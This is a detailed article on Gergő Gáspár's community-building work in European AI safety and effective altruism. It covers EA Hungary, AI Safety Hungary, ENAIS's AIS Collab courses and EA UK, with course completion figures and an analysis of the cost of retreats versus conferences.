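# Gergő Gáspár on building AI safety communities across Europe

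## Who Gergő Gáspár is and how he came to AI safety

Gergő Gáspár is a Hungarian community organiser and the director of Effective Altruism UK (EA UK), a small charity in London. He studied psychology and founded EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary. Until 2025 he also directed the European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS), which helps new groups start across the continent. He writes a blog, Building Capacity, about how such groups find people and what happens to those people afterwards. It covers topics such as drop-out rates and the cost of a retreat, and draws on courses he ran himself, often including the mistakes he made.

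AI safety is work to prevent advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, up to human extinction. Many AI safety groups grew out of effective altruism (EA), a movement whose members try to find the most effective ways to help others and put them into practice. Fieldbuilding means recruiting, training and connecting people to grow a field. Gáspár also calls it community building or capacity building.

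The AI safety field is small. According to *AI safety fieldbuilding*, a guide from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, a few dozen people worked full time on reducing risks from advanced AI in 2017, and over a thousand did by 2025. The true number may well be higher. A commenter on *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, a tally with a similar total, thought it left out dozens of organisations. 80,000 Hours also reports that nearly 1,000 people reached by a single course provider, BlueDot Impact, now have full-time AI safety roles, which would be surprising if the whole field were not much larger than that.

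### From a meetup of six to EA Hungary

Gáspár probably became an organiser in 2020. EA UK's announcement of his appointment and his own profile both give 2019, but he wrote *Community building from scratch*, his report on EA Hungary's first year, much closer to the events. In it, he said he learned about EA sometime in 2020, met a few other people from Hungary at an online conference that June, and held the first in-person meetup in August, with six people. The pandemic then pushed the meetups online. Meanwhile, he volunteered for SoGive, which analyses charities, first as an analyst and then teaching the work to others.

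In the autumn of 2021 he began a second master's degree, in philosophy, at Eötvös Loránd University (ELTE) in Budapest, and won funding to organise half-time, though the job soon filled his week. He planned a club for just one university, EA ELTE, and recruited about 20 students in two stressful weeks of advertising. He also met a student from another university, who joined the introductory course (several weeks of reading and discussion) and brought three friends. More students from outside ELTE joined the next term, so he made a poster for the whole city. He thought five or six universities in Budapest could sustain a group, and a city-wide club could recruit from all of them. He also saw a drawback, which was that an ambitious student would rather found something than become yet another volunteer in somebody else's organisation.

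The city group grew into EA Hungary. By Gáspár's count, 88 people completed the introductory course in the first year. The term-by-term figures add up to 76 full completions, or 86 with those who stopped halfway through a two-part summer course, so his total apparently includes some half courses. He also held about 110 one-to-one calls, mostly career support, and brought roughly 35 people to EAGx events (regional EA conferences) who he thinks would not otherwise have gone. He acknowledged that this proved little, since most members were still students and, apart from two people who had pledged to give away a tenth of their income, the group's impact lay in what members might do later.

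The second year went less smoothly. Gáspár hired too fast, and later admitted that he had not thought of management as a skill people have to learn.

### The turn to AI safety

Gáspár came to EA through the philosopher Peter Singer's work on poverty, and for a long time AI was not one of his main concerns. As he read more, he came to think the problem was important, but he didn't see what a psychologist could do about it. He writes in *The Hasty Start of Budapest AI Safety*, his report on the new group's first months, that a retreat for community builders in the summer of 2022 changed his mind. There he talked with other organisers about how they could contribute. Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* motivated him further.

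That autumn he piloted a technical AI safety course with about ten people in two groups. He was taking the course for the first time himself, and some participants knew more than he did. He was comfortable teaching this way only because he already knew the participants. The organization officially launched as Budapest AI Safety in February 2023, which is why some accounts date its founding to 2022 and others to 2023. It became AI Safety Hungary in early 2024, when its courses opened to the whole country.

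AI safety had its own group, even though the same people ran both, partly because it turned out to be easier to advertise than EA. The AI safety courses also attracted more academically inclined people. Gáspár believed many of them would never have applied to an EA course, though those who took AI safety seriously tended to be sympathetic to EA anyway. *Growing together*, a joint report by EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary covering late 2023 and all of 2024, gives figures for four rounds of each group's introductory course. Both groups split the course into two halves of four sessions.

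| Round | EA Hungary: applied | Finished first half | Finished all | AI Safety Hungary: applied | Finished first half | Finished all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 19 | 15 | 5 | 38 | 18 | 16 |
| Spring 2024 | 67 | 23 | 13 | 72 | 30 | 17 |
| Summer 2024 | 47 | 12 | 4 | 132 | 36 | 22 |
| Autumn 2024 | 101 | 18 | 11 | 136 | 29 | 14 |
| Total | 234 | 68 | 33 | 378 | 113 | 69 |

The AI safety course drew more applicants in every round, and about twice as many people finished it. This fits Gáspár's view, although differences in advertising could account for some of the gap. The last column shows that applications to AI Safety Hungary more than tripled between the autumns of 2023 and 2024, but the number of people who finished fell slightly. The groups had meanwhile shortened the application form and begun to rely more on paid social media adverts, so applicants in 2024 were probably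 less interested than those in 2023. Still, course leaders marked 23 of the AI safety participants who came through adverts as promising, which completion figures don't show.

### What the Hungarian groups do

The two groups do similar work for different causes: they run courses, advise people on careers, send a monthly newsletter and take members to conferences. AI Safety Hungary offers a technical track and a policy track. EA Hungary has also begun to handle course logistics for groups abroad through a project called Scaling Altruism. According to *Scaling Altruism 2.0*, the project's spring 2025 pilot involved four local communities and 35 participants.

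By the end of 2024, five people were working a combined 86 hours or so a week for AI Safety Hungary, which the group and EA Hungary put at about 2.18 full-time equivalents. Gáspár describes AI Safety Hungary as one of the few such groups with more than two full-time equivalents. EA Hungary had about 1.13, from four people who also worked for AI Safety Hungary. The money came from EA funders and from Open Philanthropy, whose *AI Safety Hungary* grant provided $22,450 for seminars, career guidance and support for courses.

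Even with this staff, the groups said they lacked the time to give career advice consistently. They attributed most of their impact to helping a few highly talented people into full-time jobs. Gáspár has declined to publish the individual cases, even anonymously, because the information is sensitive and involves a lot of guesswork about what those people would have done anyway. That seems fair to the people concerned, but it means outsiders can't check the groups' most important result.

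His profile on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, where he writes as gergo, still lists him as leading AI Safety Hungary, but this is out of date. In a job advert with a January 2026 deadline, the organisation named Milán Alexy as its director and listed Gáspár, its founder, among the advisers. An older copy of the profile, from his time at ENAIS, contains the same sentence, so he evidently kept it when he updated the profile.

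### Experiments with the introductory course

*Experiments in Local Community Building*, Gáspár's series of five forum posts, describes some of what the groups tried in their second year. The split course is the experiment with the most data. Eight weeks is a lot to ask of someone who has never heard of EA or AI safety, so the groups advertised only the first four weeks and let keen participants opt into the rest.

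His best guess was that this raised applications by 10 to 20 per cent, though he had no reliable way to measure it. Of 82 people who finished the first half, 51 finished the second (about 62 per cent), with rates for single courses ranging from 30 to 83 per cent. He had hoped that the others would come back in a later term, but most did not, even when they had seemed excited. He blamed the planning fallacy, since people expect to be less busy next semester and then are busier. The later rounds in the table look similar, with 102 full completions against 181 people who reached the halfway point (56 per cent).

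This is a good trade if the people who stopped halfway would never have signed up for eight weeks, since the group has then gained some half-informed acquaintances and given up little. But the group has lost something if the shorter offer taught people who would have finished a full course that half was enough. Nobody measured which was the case. Gáspár leaned towards the first view, reasoning that most of a group's impact comes from a few very committed members and that nobody can tell in advance who they will be. He conceded that such people might have signed up for the long course anyway.

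A second experiment fit the first four sessions into one week, before term or during a holiday. In August 2022, 23 people finished the week, and 13 of them signed up for the second half and completed it. The AI safety version in February 2023 had 22 applicants, but trouble within the team delayed its second half, and most participants did not return.

Gáspár also compared costs. The intensive courses cost about $565 and produced eight standout participants, at $71 each, while the ordinary four-week courses cost $471 and produced six, at $79 each. He rightly warned readers not to put much weight on this comparison, because one more standout in the ordinary courses would have reversed the order. He reported with more confidence that everybody found the intensive week exhausting.

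In another trial, about 40 people did the EA readings during the sessions instead of at home, and they wanted more time to talk. People in the groups that read at home often came unprepared and wanted reading time. Gáspár ended up preferring home reading for EA and in-session reading for technical material, which people understand better if they can discuss it straight away.

He closed the series in December 2023 with *You can run more than one fellowship per semester if you want*, which proposed running a weekly course and an intensive one in the same term and merging them for the second half. He had not yet tried this, but in May 2024 he added a line saying that he since had and that it had gone relatively well.

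### The blog

Gáspár started The Field Building Blog while he was at ENAIS. Community builders already had guides and resource centres, but he felt that none of these showed how the work really gets done, and he kept explaining the same points about funding and retreats to new organisers. He wrote in the opening post that the blog would at least be somewhere to send them. His larger hope was to publish the opinions organisers share with each other at conferences and retreats, which he called "just a bit too edgy to write up for the EA forum".

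A reader asked why Gáspár didn't simply use the Forum, which had more readers, a good comment system, and a section for short, informal posts that didn't need hours of polishing. Gáspár replied that he would post everything there as well. He had meant that many valuable conversations never reach the Forum although they should. Organisers lack the time to write, the readership is small because few people work in fieldbuilding, and authors worry about how they will come across. He said it is easy to sound elitist when discussing whom to recruit, and that explaining a nuanced view takes a long time.

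This mostly concedes the reader's point, because a separate blog does little to protect a nervous author if the posts appear on the Forum anyway. The blog did have one organiser willing to spend the time and take the criticism, and it offered a place for interviews and guest posts from other organisations.

In January 2026 he renamed it Building Capacity. He said the old name felt too narrow because he also expected to write about marketing, communications and culture. He added that nothing substantive would change. The eighteenth numbered post appeared that September.

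### EA UK

In June 2025 EA UK advertised for a new director. The notice, abrahamrowe's *EA UK is hiring a new Director!* (2025), described a one-person organisation with at least nine months of funding and left the strategy to the new director. By October Gáspár had moved to the board of ENAIS, which was looking for his successor and called him the incoming executive director of EA UK. He took over in January 2026, and EA UK announced the appointment on 12 February.

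The charity began in 2012 as EA London, a group that held casual monthly meetups, and changed its name in 2022, according to its EA Forum entry. It serves the whole EA community, so AI safety is only part of its work. In April 2026 Gáspár said that it takes calls from people across the country who want to get involved, and coaches some of them through a career change. He said it had also held a meetup for newcomers in London, because people had told him that the community there is hard to enter without already knowing someone. By his account, it also keeps a shared calendar of other organisers' events and had hired a team lead for the 2026 EAGxUK conference.

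The charity was not running courses, but Gáspár wanted to add some for complete beginners and for people who have finished an introduction and decided to change careers but don't know what to do next. He called that gap a "valley of death". The staff were Gáspár and a part-time virtual assistant, with one more hire planned by the end of the year. He acknowledged that the charity might be doing too many things, but said that most of them took no more than a few hours a week and that he would drop any that weren't worth the time.

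## The European Network for AI Safety and the founding of new groups

In March 2023, a month after Gáspár launched Budapest AI Safety, a group of European researchers and organisers announced ENAIS (pronounced "e-nice"). Many people in Europe already worked on AI safety, but they were spread across the continent, and local groups had little contact with each other.

In the founding announcement, ENAIS gave three reasons for a specifically European body. It could deal with local issues such as the EU's AI Act, its members could work together more easily, and free travel within the Schengen area would make events simpler to organise. The founders started with a map of cities and a database for finding collaborators nearby. They also hoped to support new communities and coworking spaces, and to help independent researchers find funding and an employer of record (a company that formally employs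 someone who works for others). Volunteers ran all this at first. They left long-term strategy to future directors and advised anyone interested in those roles not to leave their current job yet.

Gáspár was one of nine people thanked in the announcement, so he helped start ENAIS but was not its sole founder. By 2024 he was co-director with Manuel Allgaier, who had run EA Germany. In the first half of 2025 Gáspár was signing as director.

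### Keeping organisers in touch

Much of the early work was simple and cheap. In late 2024 Gáspár invited organisers to a 25-minute video call, usually held on the last Tuesday of each month. The same invitation asked them to add themselves to the ENAIS directory and subscribe to a new newsletter. A few months later, in *AIS Berlin, events, opportunities and the flipped gameboard* (Gergő, 2025), he renamed it the Fieldbuilders Newsletter and moved it to Substack.

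In mid-2025 the network added Deep Dive, a policy course it advertised as "201", meaning for people who already know the basics. The network relied heavily on people Gáspár already worked with. Kambar Orazbekov, one of the course's organisers, was the policy lead of both ENAIS and AI Safety Hungary, and Lili Csabai ran operations for the Hungarian groups while working on ENAIS's courses.

### AIS Collab

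ENAIS's largest programme is AI Safety Collab (AIS Collab), which lets many local groups run the same introductory course on the same dates. A small group that runs a course alone has to build an application form, choose readings, find discussion leaders and schedule everyone, and it may get only three applicants, too few for a good discussion. If twenty groups run the course together, those three applicants can join an online group with others who are free at the same time, and one team can handle the administration for all the groups.

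In the winter 2026 round, a local organiser's main task was to advertise the course. ENAIS, Lili and Dennis (2025) estimated in *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* that this would take two to ten hours a week before the course and at most three hours a week once it began. The central team handled applications and scheduling, and trained the discussion facilitators. Organisers could invite facilitators from their own group, but didn't have to find enough for all their participants. For the summer 2025 round, AI Safety Collab promised to help groups that had no facilitators. It also offered free help with advertising from Amplify, a marketing agency Gáspár co-founded, though groups had to pay for the adverts themselves. After the course, organisers were supposed to meet their keenest participants one to one. This is probably the most valuable part for a local group, because it gets to know people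 who might become its next members.

AI Safety Collab has become shorter. In spring 2025 it offered eight weeks of discussion on a technical or a policy track, followed by an optional four-week project. The winter 2026 course had an orientation week and four weeks of discussion, about as long as the first half of the split course in Hungary.

When ENAIS advertised for a new director in October 2025, it said that AIS Collab had "already reached thousands of participants". The figures for each round, which come from a report by AIS Collab Germany, are much smaller. AIS Collab Germany ran the first two rounds in the table, and the third was international.

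| Round | Applied | Took part | Finished | Discussion groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023 | 118 | 63 | 30 | 12 to 14 |
| Summer 2024 | 83 | 60 | 38 | 9 |
| Spring 2025 | 372 | 236 | no figure | no figure |

The three rounds had 359 participants in total. This is slightly generous, because the spring 2025 figure counts everybody who had a place in a group, whether or not they attended. Counting every applicant brings the total to 573. The summer 2025 round would have needed about 1,600 people, roughly seven times as many as the spring round, to bring the number of participants to 2,000 by October. ENAIS may have been counting courses in other countries, or people its adverts reached, but "hundreds" would have been a safer claim based on these numbers.

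The spring 2025 round was about four times as large as the one before, with little outreach beyond established local groups. The programme was also no longer particularly European. London had the most participants (32), followed by Paris and Berlin, but Moscow and Bengaluru came next, and Budapest had only five.

Evander H., gergo and ENAIS (2025), in *AI Safety Collab 2025*, told organisers that 63 per cent of participants in "recent cohorts" had finished. That matches the summer 2024 result, when 38 out of 60 finished. The completion rate was 48 per cent in winter 2023 and 55 per cent for the two rounds combined. By December 2025 ENAIS was reporting 54 per cent, which is close to that combined rate, although it looks like a decline from 63.

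The same January 2025 post gave an average satisfaction score of 8.9 out of 10, but in the German report that is the winter participants' score for the feeling of community. The winter group rated their likelihood of recommending the course to a peer at about 7.8, and the summer group at about 7. Only 18 people answered the winter survey and eight the summer one. About a quarter of respondents in each round said they planned to pursue or explore a career in AI safety, which for the summer means two people.

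AIS Collab Germany acknowledged that these results were only indicative. It estimated that the course required nine to ten hours of organisational work for each person who finished, and it recommended compulsory exercises and a follow-up survey after three months. The survey would help most, since people's career plans in the last week of a course are weak evidence of what they will do later.

### The case for Brussels

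Shared courses help existing groups. ENAIS also tried to start groups in places that had none, and its most ambitious attempt was in Brussels.

Brussels is the centre of EU policymaking, and several think tanks there work on AI safety. In 2024, however, it had no AI safety group with paid staff, and no university groups that Gergő Gáspár knew of. In a call for collaborators, he argued that both the field and the EU's new AI Office were short of senior people. Many experts in Brussels could have introduced other professionals to AI safety, but they were busy with their own policy work. A paid organiser would have the time and, if senior enough to be taken seriously, could draw on the experts' network to make a course attractive to policy professionals. Gáspár thought such courses could reach hundreds of them a year.

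He also suggested recruiting students across the whole city to start university groups, much as he had done in Budapest. A third idea was invitation-only dinners, which an organiser in Washington had found useful. He was less sure about this one because people in the think tanks already seemed to know each other, and he was still asking his contacts whether they wanted more events.

Gáspár wanted the new group to leave some work, such as approaching officials at the European Parliament, to the think tanks, which were better placed to do it. He thought starting a group was much riskier in Brussels than elsewhere because so much AI policy is made there, and he asked to hear from anyone who believed the project would do more harm than good. He didn't say what the harm might be, but presumably a new group that made mistakes could damage the reputation of everyone else working on AI safety in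 the city.

One reader pointed him to an existing programme, the EU Tech Policy Fellowship run by Training for Good. The reader, a former fellow, said it took 12 of about 300 applicants through an eight-week course, and that many of the 12 then spent six months at a think tank or civil society organisation. This partly supports Gáspár's case, since it suggests that many more people want this kind of training than can get it. But the applicants may have been mostly young people hoping to move to Brussels, while Gáspár wanted to reach professionals who already worked there.

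### Looking for founders

In a more detailed advert, ENAIS sought a founding director to set the strategy, run courses for students or mid-career professionals, give career advice, and hold networking events and retreats. The director would also help to start city and university groups, arrange placements at policy organisations, and look after budgets, staff and legal compliance. All this could take as little as 20 hours a week, which seems optimistic. Candidates needed to understand both AI safety and EU policy, and to have managed projects and people.

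ENAIS hoped to pay between €80,000 and €120,000 a year before tax, but it had not yet raised the money. It planned either to hold an open hiring round once it had funding or to help the best candidates apply for grants themselves. Until then, it collected expressions of interest through a form, which was also open to people outside Belgium. This was a reasonable way to begin, because ENAIS was talking to funders about starting groups around the world and needed to know whether anybody would run them. But it leaves good candidates waiting for a job that may never be created.

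ENAIS also looked for founders in France and the Netherlands. The Dutch search had much more to build on. *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* describes meetings, held before mid-2024, between ENAIS, student-led groups from cities such as Amsterdam, Delft and Utrecht, and two campaigning organisations. The groups counted 162 people who had completed local courses. They had intended to form working groups to pursue shared goals, but after the second meeting they realised that nobody had the time, and decided just to keep exchanging information. Hiring a national organiser was an obvious way to solve this problem.

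ENAIS published its call for a Dutch founding director in the first half of 2025. The job was almost the same as the one in Brussels, but this time six people co-signed the call with Gáspár, including a co-director of EA Netherlands and the founders of several local groups. The call led to the Dutch Network for AI Safety, which launched as part of BlueDot Impact's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam*, an evening for which 37 people registered. Dennis Howell, ENAIS's head of operations, co-founded the network. The directory *In-person AI safety communities* lists it as a collaboration with ENAIS.

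ENAIS says it also helped to start AI Safety Dublin. The group's team page lists Gáspár as ENAIS's co-director, alongside others including a data scientist, an AI consultant and a researcher with a recent doctorate from Cork. He evidently did more than send the group a guide, although the page doesn't separate his contribution from theirs.

The October 2025 job advert listed Dublin and the Dutch network among the groups ENAIS had helped to start, but not Brussels or France. The searches there had probably not produced a group by then. France already had CeSIA, the French Center for AI Safety, and one of ENAIS's board members did research for it. CeSIA also supports courses elsewhere with a free textbook and facilitator materials, and lists AIS Collab as one of them. Gáspár's strongest argument was for a group in Brussels, but that required a senior person willing to leave other work for a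 new, unfunded organisation. The Netherlands, by contrast, had local groups, an experienced organiser and a list of people who had publicly backed the idea. ENAIS seems to have been better at helping people who were nearly ready to start a group than at getting one started where it was most needed.

In August 2026, Gáspár still listed the lack of professional city organisers in most AI safety hubs as one of the field's missed opportunities.

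### The organisations he wants to see

After the searches for Brussels and France, Gáspár began to think about which organisations were missing regardless of place. In February 2025 gergo, in *What new x- or s-risk fieldbuilding organisations would you like to see?* (2025), published a tentative list. (An x-risk is a threat to humanity's survival or long-term future, and an s-risk is a risk of suffering on a vast scale.)

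He wanted separate organisations to recruit information security specialists, people with policy experience, and experienced professionals on sabbatical. People on sabbatical are an unusual but sensible target, since they have time to consider a new career and have not yet committed to one. He also wanted one organisation to develop research on s-risks and on whether digital systems could be sentient, and another to research how to govern the world and run its economy after AI transforms it. He also suggested communications projects for particular audiences, such as policymakers, young people and conservative voters. He was raising money for such a project through Amplify, so he had a stake in that suggestion.

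Gáspár did not claim to have invented these ideas. His form was open to people who wanted to start one of the projects, people already running something similar, and people with a proposal of their own, but he warned against rushing into anything ambitious. He offered to review grant applications and make introductions for those he considered a good fit, though he noted that his own fundraising experience was limited.

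Two replies showed that the list was provisional. Dušan Nešić, an ENAIS board member, wanted an organisation to work on gradual disempowerment, the possibility that people slowly lose control of society as AI takes over more of what they do. David Manheim pointed out that Heron, launched the previous year with money from Open Philanthropy, was already building a field where AI and cybersecurity overlap. Gáspár had not heard of it. He had said in the post that organisations might already be working on some of the ideas, and that such a small field could use more people working on the same thing. That is a fair reason to start a second organisation, though its founder would still want to know about the first. Gáspár published another post of this kind, *Principles-first fieldbuilding ideas*, in September 2026.

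### After Gáspár

When Gáspár left for EA UK, ENAIS advertised a job of 20 to 25 hours a week at €25 to €40 an hour, on a six-month contract renewable only if performance and funding allowed. The full contract would pay between €13,000 and €26,000. At the same hourly rates, a full-time director would earn roughly €52,000 to €83,000 a year, well below what ENAIS had hoped to pay the founder in Brussels, although Belgian taxes account for some of the difference.

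The new director was to shape the strategy, design new programmes and raise money for them. They could also decide whether ENAIS should keep starting groups. Gáspár was to help choose the director, and ENAIS wanted them to begin by early December. It is unclear who took the job.

The courses still continued, and that December Howell and Csabai announced the winter 2026 round of AIS Collab, due to run from 26 January to 1 March. The listing *AI Safety Collab Winter 2026* names Lightspeed Grants as a backer, but when a reader asked whether facilitators would be paid, ENAIS replied that it couldn't afford to pay them. With five to ten people in each discussion group, a round as large as the one in spring 2025 needs 24 to 47 groups, all led by volunteers.

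## What a local group should do, and what it should leave out

After discussing strategy with new organisers, Gáspár named three core activities for a local group in *The Three Pillars* (January 2026): spreading ideas, supporting members and helping them meet one another. He told newcomers to spend at least six months on these before trying anything ambitious, such as a conference or a research fellowship. Funders want to see a track record first, and he doubted that an organiser would still want to run the same project after six months of this work.

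### The three pillars

Spreading ideas mostly means running an introductory course. Gáspár also likes hackathons, short events where teams build something together. They may attract more ambitious people, but they cost more, especially if the group has to rent a venue.

The course supplies people for the second pillar. Gáspár asks the discussion facilitators whom he should contact, then offers those people a one-to-one call, including those who dropped out but had seemed keen. On the call he advises them on what to do next and encourages them to apply for any suitable opportunity he knows of. He also checks in with longstanding members every four to six months. He used to assume that members who had got into a selective programme or a job no longer needed him, but he found that people can get stuck when the programme ends or struggle in the new role.

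Organisers also learn from these calls what each member wants to do, so they can make useful introductions. Gáspár often ends a career call by putting the person in touch with another member, which helps them keep going. Members can also meet at paper discussions and themed meetups, without signing up for several weeks. Gáspár considers EAG (the larger international series of EA conferences) and EAGx the best places to network in both EA and AI safety, so he wants organisers to get their motivated members to apply. Organisers can advertise all of this, including the next course, in a newsletter.

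Gáspár suggests that a new group first look for people nearby who already know about AI safety, which it can do before its first course finishes. Organisers can search public databases, or ask the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which supports EA groups and conferences, for the names of past attendees who agreed to share their details.

### One to five in a hundred

Gáspár estimates that for every 100 people who take an introductory course, roughly one to five eventually move into EA or AI safety work, depending on how selective the group is. A group with 60 participants a year can therefore expect an average of 0.6 to 3 of them to do so. If each participant independently has a 1 per cent chance, nobody will move into the field from more than half of these yearly intakes (0.99 to the power of 60 is about 0.55). At 5 per cent, this will happen with about one intake in twenty. One intake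 from which nobody moves into the field is therefore weak evidence that an organiser is doing badly.

Low retention is also normal on these numbers. Gáspár thinks organisers often feel bad about it without good reason, as he did. He advises them to concentrate on the most motivated and talented participants and to expect most of the others to drift away. But he concedes that nobody has robust data on how to select people, except for predicting how engaged they will be. The follow-up call therefore matters more than the application form, because by the end of a course the facilitators have spent weeks with the participants.

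The estimate is a rule of thumb, and Gáspár published no data to support it. BlueDot Impact advertises a much higher figure, saying that 25 per cent of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months of completing a course. But BlueDot counts only graduates, while Gáspár counts everyone who takes a course, and "impactful roles" could include jobs outside AI safety.

BlueDot's figures for its 2022 alignment course are more informative. Of roughly 330 people who took it, 123 later worked more or less full time on AI safety. Eighteen of them already did so when the course began, and BlueDot estimated that only 20 of the others, about 6 per cent of everyone on the course, would not be working in the field without it. Gáspár does not subtract people who would have moved into the field anyway, so a typical local group probably makes less difference than his figure of one to five suggests.

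Even BlueDot's deduction relies partly on what participants said about themselves. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, a review of 17 programmes, found that every programme that considered what would have happened without it had relied on asking its participants. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had compared participants with applicants it narrowly rejected, although the programmes had those applicants' scores and contact details. A large provider could learn a lot from that comparison, but a local group with 60 participants a year is too small to learn much.

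### Talks, calls and outside partners

Many groups start with an introductory talk, and Gáspár has given a couple himself. He now thinks these talks are rarely worth the effort, because people can leave inspired and then carry on as before. Even a talk designed to sell the group's course brings in too few sign-ups, he says, though he gives no rates. He makes exceptions for organisers who want to practise public speaking, who can repeat an old talk without preparing, or who have been invited by a professional host who will do the organising. If the event is prestigious, he suggests getting photographs for social media, which might have more impact than the talk. He would also like an international team to stream a talk by a well-known speaker, with local groups hosting watch parties. This would be easier if the groups' courses started at the same time, as they do in AIS Collab.

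He objects to career calls with complete newcomers for much the same reason. People need to study the ideas before changing career, so such a call can mainly get them to sign up for a course, and most don't, especially if the course starts two or more weeks later. He would still take the call if the person were exceptionally talented or wealthy, or had contacted the group unprompted, because writing to an unfamiliar organisation takes more commitment than accepting a call after seeing a leaflet.

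Gáspár prefers advertising the course to PhD students, particularly those about to start, and through large university mailing lists to trying to convert professors to AI safety research. He expects some organisers to disagree. Converting a professor would be very valuable, but professors have already spent years on another subject and have to think about where they can publish and what funders will support. Academics who already work on AI safety are worth meeting as possible mentors, as are some in neighbouring fields such as mechanistic interpretability, the study of how AI models work internally.

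He is also sceptical of adding an AI safety course to the university curriculum. Arranging one can take a student organiser a lot of time, and the university may dilute the content. Even a professor with full control would be teaching students who came for the credits, whereas members of a reading group give up their free time. His evidence is one anecdote from a top university, where the course produced few highly engaged students even though the teaching assistants understood the subject well. A credit course might still reach people who would never join a club, and one anecdote isn't enough to tell whether that makes up for their weaker motivation.

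His argument against joint projects with other local charities is weaker. He says that most of them are ineffective, and that otherwise nobody would need EA. But a charity can be poor at its own work and still know many capable people. His practical example is better. Several groups, including his own, tried hackathons with several tracks and were unhappy with the results. Participants tended to choose something familiar, such as AI in healthcare, over reducing existential risk. He does recommend approaching organisations that work with talented people, such as those running camps for winners of maths competitions.

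He treats lobbying separately because funders such as Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) don't count it as fieldbuilding, so groups can't spend fieldbuilding grants on it.

### Retreats or summits

In *Against (most) community retreats* (2025), Gáspár argued that most local groups shouldn't prioritise retreats, although he loves them and one for community builders helped turn him towards AI safety in 2022. He meant the usual EA retreat, where about 20 people meet for two or three days, often with all expenses covered, including travel. He made exceptions for staff retreats and for those aimed at policymakers, very wealthy people, or highly talented young people from several countries.

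Gáspár would rather see groups hold an EA summit than a retreat. A summit is a one-day local conference for at least 60 people and sometimes as many as 200. He argued that only a couple of people at a typical retreat are likely to move into a high-impact job, because most communities are too small to be selective and it is awkward to turn away local members. He had also seen no success story from a retreat that a larger event couldn't have produced. For a similar cost, he would prefer to have two to five times as many people of the same ability at a summit.

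His cost data came from Ollie Base of CEA. In *Which CEA-funded community-building events are cost-effective?* (2023), Base compared five EAGx conferences with seven retreats, all held in the second half of 2022. He surveyed attendees three to eight months later and counted their new connections, meaning people they would feel comfortable asking for a favour. He also scored their written accounts of what the event had led to, from 1 point (being inspired to take an opportunity more seriously) to 50 (starting a project).

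| | EAGx conferences | Retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Attendees | 3,568 | 129 |
| Cost per person | about $880 | about $1,573 |
| New connections per person | 7.1 | 6.8 |
| Adjusted cost per connection | about $152 | about $310 |
| Adjusted cost per impact point | about $1,219 | about $1,711 |

The adjusted costs allow for the chance that an event would have happened without CEA's support. Base's best guess was that the conferences were about 1.8 times as cost-effective, but he thought anything from 0.7 to 3 times was plausible and was only about 75 per cent confident that they were more cost-effective at all. When a reader persuaded him to cap the highest scores at 5 points, the gap in cost per impact point almost disappeared ($1,639 against $1,724). He replied that it was reasonable to weight jobs and new projects heavily because the events were meant to produce them.

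A bigger problem with applying his results to local groups is that five of the seven retreats were for organisers, several of whom came from different countries or from across a continent. This helps explain the price, and it makes the retreats a poor guide to a weekend away with the members of one city group.

Readers gave much lower costs for ordinary retreats. One had organised a retreat for 65 people in France in 2025 for €156 per person, including the organiser's own time. Another used median figures from *Insights and Best Practices for CEA Group Support-Funded Retreats*, an intern's study of retreats run with CEA grants, to calculate a cost of $137 per person for university groups and $214 for city and national groups. Some of those groups also charged a fee, so their full costs were higher than their grants.

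EA Netherlands told Base that the most expensive of three early retreats cost €260 per person, excluding staff time, and that participants in its retreats made an average of 4.6 connections each. That is at most about €57 per connection, compared with $124 at the EAGx conferences before any adjustment. Staff time would have to roughly double the cost of the Dutch retreats to make them as expensive per connection as the conferences.

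Gáspár accepted that retreats may have become cheaper, but said conferences probably had too, and that he would be very surprised if a retreat could match a one-day event on cost. Base partly agreed with both sides. He still thought larger events were usually better for helping many people the organiser doesn't know well, and that retreats were useful for a small group whose needs the organiser understands.

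If a summit is as valuable to each person as a retreat, it is more cost-effective if it costs less than about $137 to $214 per person. That seems achievable with local attendees and no beds to pay for. But Base found similar value at retreats and at EAGx conferences, which usually last a weekend, and he had no data on one-day summits. People have less time to meet at a summit, and Gáspár noted that summit attendees tend to be newer to EA and so less able to use the connections they make. He also said he would love to know what summits cost.

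Other readers thought he was comparing things with different purposes. One gave the example of a recent course graduate with impostor syndrome who is too nervous to approach senior people at a conference. A retreat might give this person the confidence to do so, so the two events could be worth more together than separately. The intern's study also found that most of retreats' value came from social outcomes, especially deeper connections. Base's survey may have missed some of this, since a pleasant half-hour chat and a lasting friendship can each count as one connection. One reader had been to about five EA conferences and could think of nobody from them whom they would still ask for a favour after six months, but considered almost everyone from a single retreat a decade earlier a friend.

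Gáspár replied that a group could help the nervous graduate more cheaply. He added that most communities can't afford both events unless they hold them a year apart, and by then the momentum is lost. The reader proposed choosing at random among suitable applicants to a retreat and then following up with everyone. Gáspár liked the idea of measuring the effect more rigorously but thought the sample would be too small.

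For a group that can run only one event a year and wants to reach new people, the summit still looks like the better choice. This is much less clear for a group with a dozen committed members who barely know each other. Asya Bergal, a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, included both kinds of event in her wish list in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026): larger AI risk events for newcomers, similar to EAG, and retreats where promising students meet professionals in the field. Bringing in professionals partly addresses Gáspár's complaint that the usual retreat does little for people's careers.

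### Conferences online and in Paris

EAGxVirtual, which was held online, was the cheapest event in Base's analysis. It cost about $50 to $80 per person and produced roughly half as many connections per person as the in-person conferences, which made it by far the most cost-effective. Some of his readers distrusted this result because a very cheap event can look good on this measure while achieving very little, and because the measure doesn't count attendees' time.

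Gáspár thinks people get less from online conferences partly because they make less effort. In *Online EAGs are underrated* (2025), he observed that many attendees fill their calendars with meetings at an in-person event but only listen to a few talks at an online one. He recommends booking just as many meetings online, where it is easier to keep calls short or reschedule them, even to the following week. He admits that online events are less fun, make it harder to build trust, and may attract fewer senior people. One reader found the latest online conference more useful than two in-person ones. Another wanted to book more meetings but found fewer experienced people, some of whom didn't respond.

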